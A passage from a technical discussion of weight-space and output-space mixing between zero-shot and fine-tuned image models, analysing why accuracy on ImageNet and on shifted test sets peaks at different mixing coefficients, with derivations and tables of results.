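Direct measurements support the mechanism, but the effect is small. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Living-17, an animal dataset whose shifted images show different subtypes, such as brown bears instead of black bears. The features of in-distribution images moved by 0.0188 on average, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is well outside the measurement error, but the features of shifted images still moved almost as far. In the linear model, they would not move at all in unfamiliar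 directions.

The experiments also supported two of the theory's conditions. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning all layers was more accurate on the shifted animals than training only the last layer (71% versus 66%). It was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the fine-tuning dataset CIFAR-10 (92.3% versus 82.7%). Distortion should therefore do little harm on near-copies such as ImageNetV2, where the peak is usually close to ImageNet's.

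Distortion can't be the whole cause, since the peaks also separate when fine-tuning changes only the linear classifier. For ViT-B/16, fine-tuning only the classifier lowers ImageNet-R accuracy by 6.8 points, more than half of the 12.0 points lost when fine-tuning end-to-end. The remainder could come from distortion or from new cues that the encoder learned, but we can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

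## Overfitting the training sample

Overfitting covers two problems. A model can fit accidents of its particular training images, such as a wrong label or a few dozen leopards that all happen to face left. This doesn't help on new images, whether they are ImageNet photographs or sketches. A model can also fit patterns across a whole dataset, such as the watermarks in ImageNet's carton photographs, which help on held-out ImageNet images but fail elsewhere. More images from the same source would fix the first problem but not the second.

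The first problem, sample overfitting, could well explain why even in-distribution accuracy peaks before α = 1, which the two-feature example left unexplained. It is unlikely to explain the distance between that peak and the shifted-data peak.

### Why the ImageNet peak comes before the end

If fine-tuning had unlimited data and ran until the loss was as low as possible, the fine-tuned model would have the lowest in-distribution loss of any network on the path, and the best α would be 1. With a finite sample, training minimizes the loss on that sample, and the loss on new images can be lowest elsewhere. So if the in-distribution loss is lowest before α = 1, either the sample was too small or training stopped short of the minimum. Training can stop short because it uses small random batches of images, which make the weights jitter around the minimum. This argument is about loss, and accuracy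 may peak at a different α.

The sweeps by Wortsman and colleagues mostly fit this account. A linear classifier has far fewer adjustable weights than a whole network, so it is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training sample, and in the four linear-classifier runs ImageNet accuracy barely falls after its peak. In the two end-to-end CLIP runs it falls by 0.9 and 1.3 points. But it hardly falls in the end-to-end runs for ALIGN and the JFT network, which also changed every weight but used a much lower learning rate, so the number of adjustable weights can't be the only factor.

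A short calculation shows what sample overfitting does to the two peaks. It is new, and it treats error as squared distance from an ideal set of weights. Measure all weights from the zero-shot model. Let a be the ideal weights for the fine-tuning distribution and b the ideal weights for the shifted one. Training on a finite sample gives a + ε, where ε is random with mean zero and total variance v. The mixture is then α(a + ε), and its expected squared distances from the two ideals are

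(1 − α)²‖a‖² + α²v and ‖αa − b‖² + α²v.

The first is smallest at α = ‖a‖²/(‖a‖² + v) and the second at α = a·b/(‖a‖² + v). Noise in the sample moves both peaks towards the zero-shot model by the same factor, so the ratio of the shifted peak to the in-distribution peak is a·b/‖a‖², which doesn't depend on v. If the two distributions had the same ideal weights, the peaks would coincide however small the sample was.

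The peaks could still separate with a = b if the accidents did more damage on shifted images than on ImageNet, so that v was larger under shift. For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end-to-end, with peaks at 0.70 and 0.40, v under shift would have to be 3.5 times its ImageNet value. For the linear classifier on the same model, with peaks at 0.90 and 0.35, it would have to be about 17 times as large, which seems unlikely for a classifier that shows almost no sample overfitting on ImageNet.

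One shouldn't read actual coefficients off formulas like these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, tested one with the same form. They blended CLIP's text encoding of each class with the average encoding of K labelled images, giving the images a share λ. The squared error of the blend is smallest at

λ = g²/(g² + v),

where g is the distance between the text encoding and the true class average, and v shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Few images therefore favour the zero-shot side. But the formula put λ at about 0.96 on average, and the resulting classifiers were 8.5 points less accurate than those with the best λ. With four images per class of Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, accuracy peaked near λ = 0.09. One reason is that 78% of the squared distance between text and image encodings is an offset that all classes share, and it has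 little effect on which class scores highest. Squared distance can indicate which way a peak moves, but it is a bad guide to where the peak is.

### ImageNetV2 as a fresh sample

ImageNetV2 comes closest to a direct test of whether overfitting the training sample explains the gap. Its images, like ImageNet's held-out images, are new to the model, so fitting accidents of the training sample helps on neither set. If sample overfitting were the only cause, accuracy on both sets should peak at the same distance from the zero-shot model. If the cause is instead that the model learns regularities peculiar to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNetV2 should peak closer to the zero-shot model, but only slightly, because ImageNetV2's collection procedure closely followed ImageNet's.

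When ViT-B/16 is fine-tuned end-to-end, accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 peaks at the same coefficient. In six of Wortsman and colleagues' ten runs, the range of best coefficients for ImageNetV2 overlaps the range for ImageNet. In the other four, including the end-to-end run of ViT-L/14@336, the ImageNetV2 range lies closer to the zero-shot model.

The table shows how many points accuracy falls between the best network on the path and the fine-tuned model at its end. This second comparison doesn't depend on finding exactly where a flat peak lies.

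| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 1.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336, end-to-end | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| ALIGN, end-to-end | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, end-to-end | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| BASIC-M, both encoders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| BASIC-L, both encoders | 0.4 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, linear classifier | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
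| CLIP ViT-L/14@336, linear classifier | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| ALIGN, linear classifier | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, linear classifier | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Accuracy drops more on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet in every run, and the drop on the full set of shifted data is several times larger still. ImageNetV2's new photographs were evidently not a perfect resample of ImageNet. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about recreated test sets in general.

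Difficulty may account for part of the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Harder images are more often near the point where the model's answer changes, so the same damage to the model could cause more errors on them. This nearly explains the difference for ViT-B/16, whose errors increase by 7% on ImageNet and 9% on ImageNetV2 over the last part of the path. It does not fully explain the larger differences for ViT-L/14@336 (7% and 13%) or BASIC-L (3% and 13%). Results on two recreated versions of CIFAR-10 are also unclear. A CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 ends 0.8 points below the best mixture on the original test set, 2.1 below on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.1 below on CIFAR-10.2. Relative to the errors already present, however, the drop is largest on the original test set and smallest on CIFAR-10.2.

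So testing on new images does not by itself move the peak far. The much earlier peaks on drawings, odd viewpoints and difficult photographs would then come from how those images differ from ImageNet's. The comparison cannot identify which difference matters, because cues that stop working, distorted features and a loss of pretrained knowledge would all do little harm to accuracy on a near-copy of ImageNet.

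### Learning rates and the amount of data

If the model lost accuracy under shift because it fitted accidents of the training sample, it should also lose accuracy on ImageNet's held-out images. In the learning-rate experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, it mostly didn't. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ improved ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points and reduced it under shift by 8. The two runs mentioned earlier, whose rates span the last factor of ten in that range, differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 under shift. The higher rate might have made the model fit more accidents and also learn more that is useful on ImageNet, but these two effects would have to cancel almost exactly.

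Data augmentation, such as random crops, mirror images and changes of colour, makes it harder for a network to memorise individual photographs. Wortsman and colleagues repeated these experiments with stronger augmentation and found similar trends.

The best α in-distribution depends strongly on the number of training images. For the linear classifiers of Wortsman and colleagues, it was small with one example per class and rose with more. The calculation above implies this pattern, because v falls as the sample grows. That experiment did not cover shifted data, so it does not show whether the shifted peak moves too.

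A comparison across two of their experiments gives a hint. They also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 end-to-end on 16 images per class, which is about an eightieth of ImageNet. Accuracies at α = 0.5 were:

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 48.2 | 77.6 |
| 16 images per class | 72.4 | 49.7 | 78.5 |
| All of ImageNet | 81.7 | 53.9 | 78.7 |

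The extra images add 9.3 points on ImageNet, 4.2 on the sketches and only 0.2 on ImageNet-R. The learning rates differed, and results at one value of α can't show where accuracy peaks. Still, if overfitting the sample were limiting accuracy on ImageNet-R, 80 times as much data should have helped more. A full test would fine-tune on samples of several sizes and sweep α on both kinds of test data each time. Both peaks should approach α = 1 as the sample grows if chance features of the sample separate them, but the shifted peak should stop well short of 1 if the distributions have different ideal weights.

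A small sample doesn't always produce an early peak, even in-distribution. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They made four passes through only 2,818 examples and evaluated mixtures of the original and fine-tuned weights.

| α | English test items | Multilingual test items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 61.2 |
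| 0.5 | 89.6 | 71.7 |
| 0.7 | 91.9 | 71.7 |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 73.6 |
| 1.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| 1.5 | 91.8 | 73.3 |

Neither accuracy peaks before α = 1, the fine-tuned model. Values above 1 continue the path beyond it. The multilingual items are a mild shift, since 399 of the training examples were not in English. There are only 322 multilingual items, so 0.9 points is three items. The formula that uses the endpoint gap and the midpoint gain predicts both peaks at 0.86, which is too early. Fine-tuning improved this model a lot, and most of the improvement evidently carried over to other languages.

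When CLIP is trained on only a few images per class, the small sample can also do harm through the training algorithm. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. With so few images, that estimate is too small, so the steps are too large. With one image per class, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent on the three datasets they examined. Scaling Adam down so that the first steps matched raised its average accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0% across six datasets and five sample sizes, slightly above the 74.9% of plain gradient descent. The correction changed neither the images nor the set of adjustable weights, so much of what had looked like overfitting from too many weights came from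 moving too far from the pretrained model.

### What changes as training goes on

Longer training gives a model more opportunity to memorise. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) measured this by fine-tuning a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) 40 times on each of eight image datasets, leaving out different training images each time. An image's memorisation score is the model's average confidence in the correct class when the image was in the training set, minus the average when it was left out. The score for the hardest images rose from 0.21 after 256 steps to 0.45 after 2,048, while the score for the easiest never exceeded 0.01.

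Over the same period, average held-out accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, so the models generalised better even as they memorised. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports no decline from even longer training. In that paper, ViT-B/32 averaged 90.4% on eight tasks after 2,000 steps, 90.2% after 4,000 and 90.5% after 8,000. Overfitting to the sample still does some harm in these models, but the gains from training outweigh it, so held-out accuracy doesn't rise and then fall as it does in the familiar pattern of overfitting. Because that harm remains, a mixture can still improve on a fully trained network.

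Horoi and colleagues also found that mixing removes memorised material first. They added up the weight changes from all eight tasks in one network. The combined network misclassified some training images that the individual models had classified correctly, and more than half of these were among the hardest 30%. With one common method of adding up the changes, the combined network was about 3 points less accurate after 2,048 steps of fine-tuning than after 256. However, the eight tasks can interfere with one another, and longer training did not reduce the accuracy of a plain average of the eight models. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the path from a zero-shot model to one fine-tuned model.

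Andreassen and colleagues followed both kinds of accuracy through fine-tuning. Most of their networks were Big Transfer models, image classifiers pretrained on labelled collections of up to 300 million images. They measured effective robustness, which is shifted-data accuracy minus the accuracy one would expect from a model's in-distribution accuracy:

ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in).

The function β comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)). During fine-tuning, effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random starting weights had little effective robustness at any point in training.

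In these runs, effective robustness fell while both accuracies were still rising, because shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. This fall is easy to mistake for an early peak in shifted accuracy.

The same thing happens along the mixing path. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896. Applying their line to the accuracies of ViT-B/16 gives:

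| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Expected on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.20 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 64.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 69.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.70 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 0.5 |

Effective robustness is highest at the zero-shot model and declines all the way to the fine-tuned model, even though ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy peak at about the same α. What the model learns from ImageNet transfers well enough to keep raising ImageNetV2 accuracy until about that α, but the matching peaks don't show that all of it transfers fully.

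Andreassen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training on random subsamples of ImageNet has no effect on effective robustness. A smaller sample lowers accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data, but the two accuracies keep their usual relationship. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overfitting to accidents of the sample does extra harm under shift, though the finding comes from ordinary ImageNet models and not from fine-tuned zero-shot ones.

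The other result concerns forgetting in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39% while it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but, at least for this small network, did not preserve any more of its effective robustness.

Fitting more weights does not always make a model less robust, either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods on images in styles that were absent from training. Fine-tuning the full network gave the highest average accuracy on those styles, 73%, and training only a linear classifier gave the lowest, 61%.

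### Stopping early and averaging along the way

Stopping early is the usual remedy for overfitting the training sample. But when Wortsman and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the early-stopped models fell below the curve for the mixtures. This suggests that mixing does more than undo the last part of training, since otherwise a checkpoint saved partway through should do as well as a mixture.

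This comparison is somewhat biased against the checkpoints, because the learning rate shrinks towards zero over a run, which lets the weights settle, and a model saved halfway hasn't settled. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) finds that averaging weights from successive steps helps a lot early in training and less towards the end, and attributes this to the similarity between averaging and lowering the learning rate. However, as noted earlier, the runs with fewer passes through the data did not match the mixtures either, even though their learning rate did shrink on schedule.

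A moving average does much better. Let w_t be the weights after step t, with w_0 = θ0. One keeps a second set of weights μ, starts it at the zero-shot model, and updates it after every step:

μ_t = β·μ_{t−1} + (1 − β)·w_t.

The decay β is slightly below 1. Writing out all T steps gives

μ_T = β^T·θ0 + (1 − β)·Σ β^{T−t}·w_t,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The coefficients in the second term add up to 1 − β^T. Dividing that term by 1 − β^T therefore gives a proper average m of the weights along the run, and

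μ_T = β^T·θ0 + (1 − β^T)·m.

The moving average is exactly a mixture of the zero-shot model and m, with α = 1 − β^T. Wortsman and colleagues noted this identity and found that varying β moves the result along the same curve as varying α. Ten passes through ImageNet in batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps, so a decay of β = 0.9999 gives α = 0.92 and β = 0.99999 gives α = 0.22.

If the average starts from zero instead, and one corrects for that start, the result is m itself. Using m improved both ImageNet and shifted accuracy over the final weights, because averaging along the run smooths out fluctuations in training. Mixing m with the zero-shot model is an additional step that could further improve accuracy under shift. The two steps thus address the two kinds of overfitting separately.

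Because α depends on T, the moving average stays close to its starting point when training is short. With a decay of 0.9999 and only 1,000 steps, α is about 0.10. This may explain the results of *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026), where networks predicted the properties of materials from images of their structure. With small training budgets, using the moving average instead of the final weights increased errors by a factor of up to 14.

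## Decorrelated errors

When two models make different mistakes, averaging them can cancel part of their errors. If one scores the correct class 2 points too high and the other scores it 1 point too low, their average is only half a point too high. If both score it too high, the average's error is between theirs, so it is worse than the better model. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how often the two errors are in the same direction. This is a good explanation of why a mixture can beat both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't explain well why the best mixture differs between ImageNet and shifted data.

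### The best weight on the fine-tuned model

Let e₀ and e₁ be the errors of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models in some score, and suppose that both average zero over the test images. V0 and V1 are their variances, and C is their covariance, which is positive if the two models tend to err in the same direction. A mixture of the outputs has the error (1 − α)·e₀ + α·e₁, with variance

(1 − α)²·V0 + α²·V1 + 2α(1 − α)·C.

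Setting the slope to zero gives

α* = (V0 − C)/(V0 + V1 − 2C).

The peak lies between the two models if the covariance of their errors, C, is smaller than both variances. Otherwise the better model does best on its own. When the errors are uncorrelated, some mixture always beats both models, even if one is much worse.

Suppose V0 is 2 on both distributions, while V1 is 1 in-distribution and 3 under shift. The table shows the best coefficient for each distribution and the variance that remains at that coefficient.

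| Covariance C | In-distribution peak | Variance left | Shifted-data peak | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.625 | 0.44 | 0.417 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.375 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Reading up the table, the errors become less correlated, mixing removes more of the variance, and the two peaks move closer together. They are 0.67 apart at C = 1 and only 0.21 apart at C = −0.5. Rewriting the formula shows why:

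α* = 1/2 + (V0 − V1)/(2(V0 + V1 − 2C)).

A smaller covariance C makes the denominator larger and moves the peak towards the middle from either side. The peak's position follows the earlier formula, 1/2 + Δ/(8h), with squared error in place of accuracy. The endpoint gap Δ is V0 − V1 and the midpoint gain h is (V0 + V1 − 2C)/4, so C affects only the midpoint gain.

The peaks differ in this example because the fine-tuned model's variance triples under shift while the zero-shot model's stays the same. If V0, V1 and C all tripled, the images would be harder for both models, but the peak would not move. A lower covariance on shifted data could by itself move the peak toward the zero-shot model, but only if the fine-tuned model is better on that data too, and never past 0.5. With V0 = 2 and V1 = 1 on both distributions, lowering C from 0.5 to −0.5 moves the peak from 0.75 to 0.625.

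### Are the errors of the two models independent?

Zhu and colleagues use the version with C = 0 to justify a method that chooses a weight for each image. They write a model's probability for a class as the true probability plus a bias for that class plus an error that depends on the image. They assume that the bias is zero, because earlier work had largely corrected it. From a 1996 analysis by Tumer and Ghosh they take the result that a classifier's avoidable error rate E is the variance of its error divided by a constant, which is the same for every model. If the two errors are also independent, the best weight on the fine-tuned model is

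α* = V0/(V0 + V1) = E0/(E0 + E1).

They then treat this weight as proportional to the fine-tuned model's accuracy divided by the zero-shot model's, which does not follow from the formula. Accuracies of 90% and 80% have the same ratio as 45% and 40%, but the formula gives a weight of 0.67 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second.

We can test the formula on the paper's sweep of the output-space ensemble for ViT-B/16, which used steps of 0.1. The calculated peaks below are new, and they treat each model's whole error rate as avoidable.

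| Test set | Zero-shot error (%) | Fine-tuned error (%) | Calculated peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.7 | 18.7 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 38.1 | 29.4 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 51.7 | 54.9 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 45.8 | 49.5 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.9 | 63.4 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.4 | 34.4 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 41.6 | 46.3 | 0.47 | 0.3 |

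The peaks calculated from the error rates are correctly closer to the fine-tuned model for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 than for the other sets, but every one is too close to it. Adding positive covariance can't correct this, because it would move the calculated peaks away from 0.5 in both directions, which helps on the four sets below 0.5 but makes ImageNet worse. The fine-tuned model seems to affect the average more than its nominal weight implies, as it would if it gave more extreme probabilities than the zero-shot model.

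Independence is doubtful anyway, because the fine-tuned model started out as the zero-shot model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they derive the weight with the covariance included:

α* = 1/(1 + (V1 − C)/(V0 − C)),

which is the formula above in another form. To estimate it, they adjusted both models' confidence on validation data, took the true probability to be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and subtracted this from each model's probabilities. They grouped the test images by their distance from training images that only the fine-tuned model had classified correctly. The average best weight fell as the distance grew, so the trend they rely on survives when the errors are correlated. However, all the averages lie between about 0.35 and 0.55. The appendix also doesn't specify whether the variances are taken over classes or over images, which makes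 the values hard to compare with a peak coefficient.

For the independence assumption, they cite *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which instead assumes that the two models' outputs are independent once the correct class is known. That paper pairs a standard model, which relies on dataset-specific cues, with a robust model, which relies on features that keep their meaning. If both models are calibrated (answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and all classes are equally common, adding the models' class scores is at least as accurate as any other way of combining their outputs.

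The reason is that Bayes' rule combines the two models' predictions by multiplying their odds. Suppose one model gives cat a probability of 80% and the other gives dog 60%. The odds for cat are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, and their product is 8 to 3, or 73% for cat. Multiplying odds is the same as adding scores on a logarithmic scale. Both models get equal weight, even if one is much more accurate, because a calibrated model that is often wrong already gives less confident scores. Under these assumptions, the in-distribution peak would be at 0.5 for every pair of models, whereas in the variance formula it would be at 0.5 only if V0 = V1.

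Kumar and colleagues also consider changes in the cues. If the cues are missing and the standard model's scores are all zero, the mixture gives the robust model's answers at every α below 1, so the accuracy curve is flat and has no early peak. If the cues point to the wrong class, the equal mixture's accuracy falls between those of the two models. As in the two-feature example, accuracy can peak early inside the path only if the cues are still slightly useful.

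Averaged over eleven natural shifts, their calibrated ensemble with equal weights was more accurate than either model on both kinds of data:

| Model | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble did less well on three shifts that researchers had constructed to make the cues misleading. These results make it plausible that the two models' errors are far from fully correlated under natural shifts. They don't show where accuracy peaks, because the weights were fixed.

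### Measuring how different the mistakes are

The variance formula has a counterpart for right and wrong answers. Count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, let V0 and V1 be the two error rates, and let C be the share of images that both models get wrong. Then V0 − C is the share of gained images, V1 − C is the share of lost images, and α* is the number of gained images divided by the total of gained and lost images, the same result as in the simple model of switching points. The denominator, V0 + V1 − 2C, is the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right, which Wortsman and colleagues call prediction diversity.

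Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured the same quantity under the name error inconsistency. They paired an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with dozens of other networks of similar accuracy, calibrated them all, and averaged the scores of each pair. Some of the results on ImageNet, in percent:

| Partner of the ResNet-50 | Partner's accuracy | Images only one model gets right | Accuracy of the pair |
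|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 from a new random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| SimCLR, trained on ImageNet with a different objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 78.4 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 21.4 | 83.2 |
| Zero-shot ALIGN | 75.5 | 23.0 | 83.4 |

Two networks that differ only in their random initialization make mostly the same mistakes, while a zero-shot model makes very different ones. Pairing the ResNet-50 with a zero-shot model raises accuracy by about 7 points, compared with about 1 point for pairing it with a copy trained from a different initialization.

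The gain also grows faster than diversity. In the simple model of switching points, the midpoint gain is a quarter of the images that only one model gets right, but it is about an eighth for the two ResNet-50s and nearly a third for the pairs with a zero-shot model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. For instance, a small CLIP model did better on classes of man-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on classes from nature. In very different pairs, the model that is right tends to be the more confident one.

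Combining a model with a clearly less accurate one can still improve accuracy. Adding a zero-shot CLIP model with an accuracy of only 63% raised a ResNet-50 from about 76% to 78%. Exactly one of the two models was right on 26.8% of the images, so given their accuracies, only the CLIP model was right on about 7%. The variance formula allows for this improvement because it gives the worse model a positive weight whenever C is below the better model's variance.

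Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also varied the weights within pairs of similar accuracy and found the best value at or near 0.5. The formula also gives 0.5 when V0 = V1, whatever the covariance. They suspect that calibration explains their result, because it puts the two models' scores on a comparable scale. In these pairs, greater diversity raised the peak of the curve but left it near 0.5.

Wortsman and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with the fine-tuned linear classifier on the same encoder. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data are almost identical, so the researchers trained pairs on random halves of ImageNet as a baseline. They judged the zero-shot and fine-tuned models to be diverse relative to this baseline, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. They plotted prediction diversity without giving the numbers, but it can't be smaller than the difference between two models'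 accuracies. For ViT-L/14@336, it must be at least 8.6% on ImageNet, where the linear classifier is more accurate, and at least 3.7% on ImageNet-R, where the zero-shot model is more accurate.

The baseline is easy to exceed because both of its classifiers use the same features and learn from the same kind of images. For the two peaks, it matters more that the models are diverse on both kinds of data. This diversity can explain why accuracy peaks inside the path on every test set, but not why the peaks are in different places.

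Wortsman and colleagues also used a measure that ignores the correct answers, the complement of centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let S_f and S_g be matrices with one row for each image and one column for each number in a model's representation of it, shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

CKA = ‖S_gᵀS_f‖² / (‖S_fᵀS_f‖·‖S_gᵀS_g‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the two models arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, so 1 − CKA measures how differently they arrange them. They used a random 10,000 images where a dataset was larger than that. By this measure, too, the two models counted as diverse.

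However, two models can represent images differently and still make the same mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a ResNet with six networks and found that CKA did not correlate well with how much the models' errors overlapped. Prediction diversity is therefore more relevant than CKA to the argument about averaging.

### Networks that never shared weights

Wortsman and colleagues ran an experiment that tests whether an early peak on shifted data comes from the path between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. If it does, the peak should disappear when the second model is unrelated to the first. They averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of each of two EfficientNets, convolutional networks that other researchers had trained with a method called Noisy Student. EfficientNet-B6 is about as accurate on ImageNet as the fine-tuned CLIP model, and EfficientNet-L2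 is more accurate. Here α is the EfficientNet's share of the average.

| α | B6: ImageNet | B6: shifted average | L2: ImageNet | L2: shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot CLIP) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.4 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 72.9 | 88.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 (EfficientNet alone) | 86.5 | 62.3 | 88.3 | 71.5 |

Among the values in the table, ImageNet accuracy is highest at 0.75 and the shifted average at 0.5 for both networks. So the peaks can occur at different values without a shared path, shared starting weights or any fine-tuning of the zero-shot model. Distortion of CLIP's features can't be the reason here, since the EfficientNets never had those features.

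Three mixtures can't locate the peaks exactly. The formula with the endpoint gap and the midpoint gain puts them at 0.77 and 0.33 for B6 and at 0.80 and 0.46 for L2. The value of 0.33 is probably too low, because B6's shifted average is slightly higher at 0.5 than at 0.4. (That small lead comes entirely from ImageNetV2. On the other four sets, 0.4 is at least as good as 0.5.)

Comparing results within each test set is more direct, because the images and the zero-shot model stay the same and only the partner changes. The best coefficients below are again chosen from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75.

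| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | B6 alone | Best α with B6 | L2 alone | Best α with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 0.75 | 80.8 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 58.3 | 0.4 | 69.8 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 62.3 | 0.4 | 84.7 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 65.6 | 0.4 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 47.8 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 47.6 | 0.4 |

On ImageNet-A, B6 is 15 points less accurate than CLIP, and the best coefficient is 0.4. L2 is 7 points more accurate than CLIP on the same images, and the best coefficient is 0.75, the same as on ImageNet. The position of the peak therefore depends on whether the partner is worse or better than the zero-shot model, as the variance formula implies when V1 changes and V0 does not, and shifted images don't by themselves require an early peak. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, L2 is still much less accurate than CLIP, and the best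 coefficient stays low.

The coefficients aren't comparable with those on the weight-space path, because the two architectures may produce scores on different scales. A difference in scale could shift the peaks for all test sets together, but it can't easily explain why the peak's relative position changes for ImageNet-A but not for ImageNet-R.

### Variance is not accuracy

A mixture can have a lower squared error than the zero-shot model and still give more wrong answers. Suppose the ideal margin is 1 on every image. The zero-shot model has a margin of 0.1 everywhere, so it is always right. The fine-tuned model has a margin of −0.3 on half the images and 2.3 on the other half, so it is right half the time. Their mean squared errors are 0.81 and 1.69, and the errors are uncorrelated. The formula puts the lowest squared error, 0.55, at α = 0.81/2.5 = 0.32. But the mixture's margin on the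 first half of the images is negative when α exceeds 0.25, so the mixture with the lowest squared error is wrong on half the images.

Tumer and Ghosh's result links variance to accuracy only under favourable conditions. Its constant depends on how steeply the true probabilities change near the boundary between classes, so the result is most suitable for small errors that shift the boundary slightly. On ImageNet-A, the zero-shot ViT-B/16 misclassifies half the images and the fine-tuned model nearly two thirds, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to track variance closely.

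The word "variance" can also suggest the wrong source of error. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual theory of ensembles concerns noise that models pick up from a finite training sample. In their own model, that noise plays no part, and the errors come from cues that fail under shift. The formula for α* still holds for these systematic errors, even if they don't average to zero, provided that V0 and V1 stand for mean squared errors and C for the mean product of the errors. But the formula takes the failure of cues as an input, through V1, and does not explain it.

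Squared error also depends on the scale of a model's scores, and changing that scale can move the peak without changing any of the model's answers.

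## Differences in confidence

Two networks can give the same answer on every image and still affect a mixture differently, because one has larger class scores. A model's confidence on an image is the probability it gives to its top class. Suppose a network scores three classes 2, 1 and 1. The usual conversion makes each class's probability proportional to exp(score), so the network's confidence is 58%. Multiplying every score by five doesn't change the answer, but it raises the confidence to 99%. Lin and colleagues use this example to illustrate overconfidence.

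Fine-tuning can make scores larger than they should be. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, larger weights still lower the loss, because they push the probability of the correct class closer to 1. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one model's scores are large enough, the average gives the same answers as that model.

### A hidden mixing weight

Let f₀ and f₁ be the scores of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on a common scale, and suppose that the fine-tuned model's actual scores are λ times larger. The output-space ensemble is then

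(1 − α)·f₀ + αλ·f₁.

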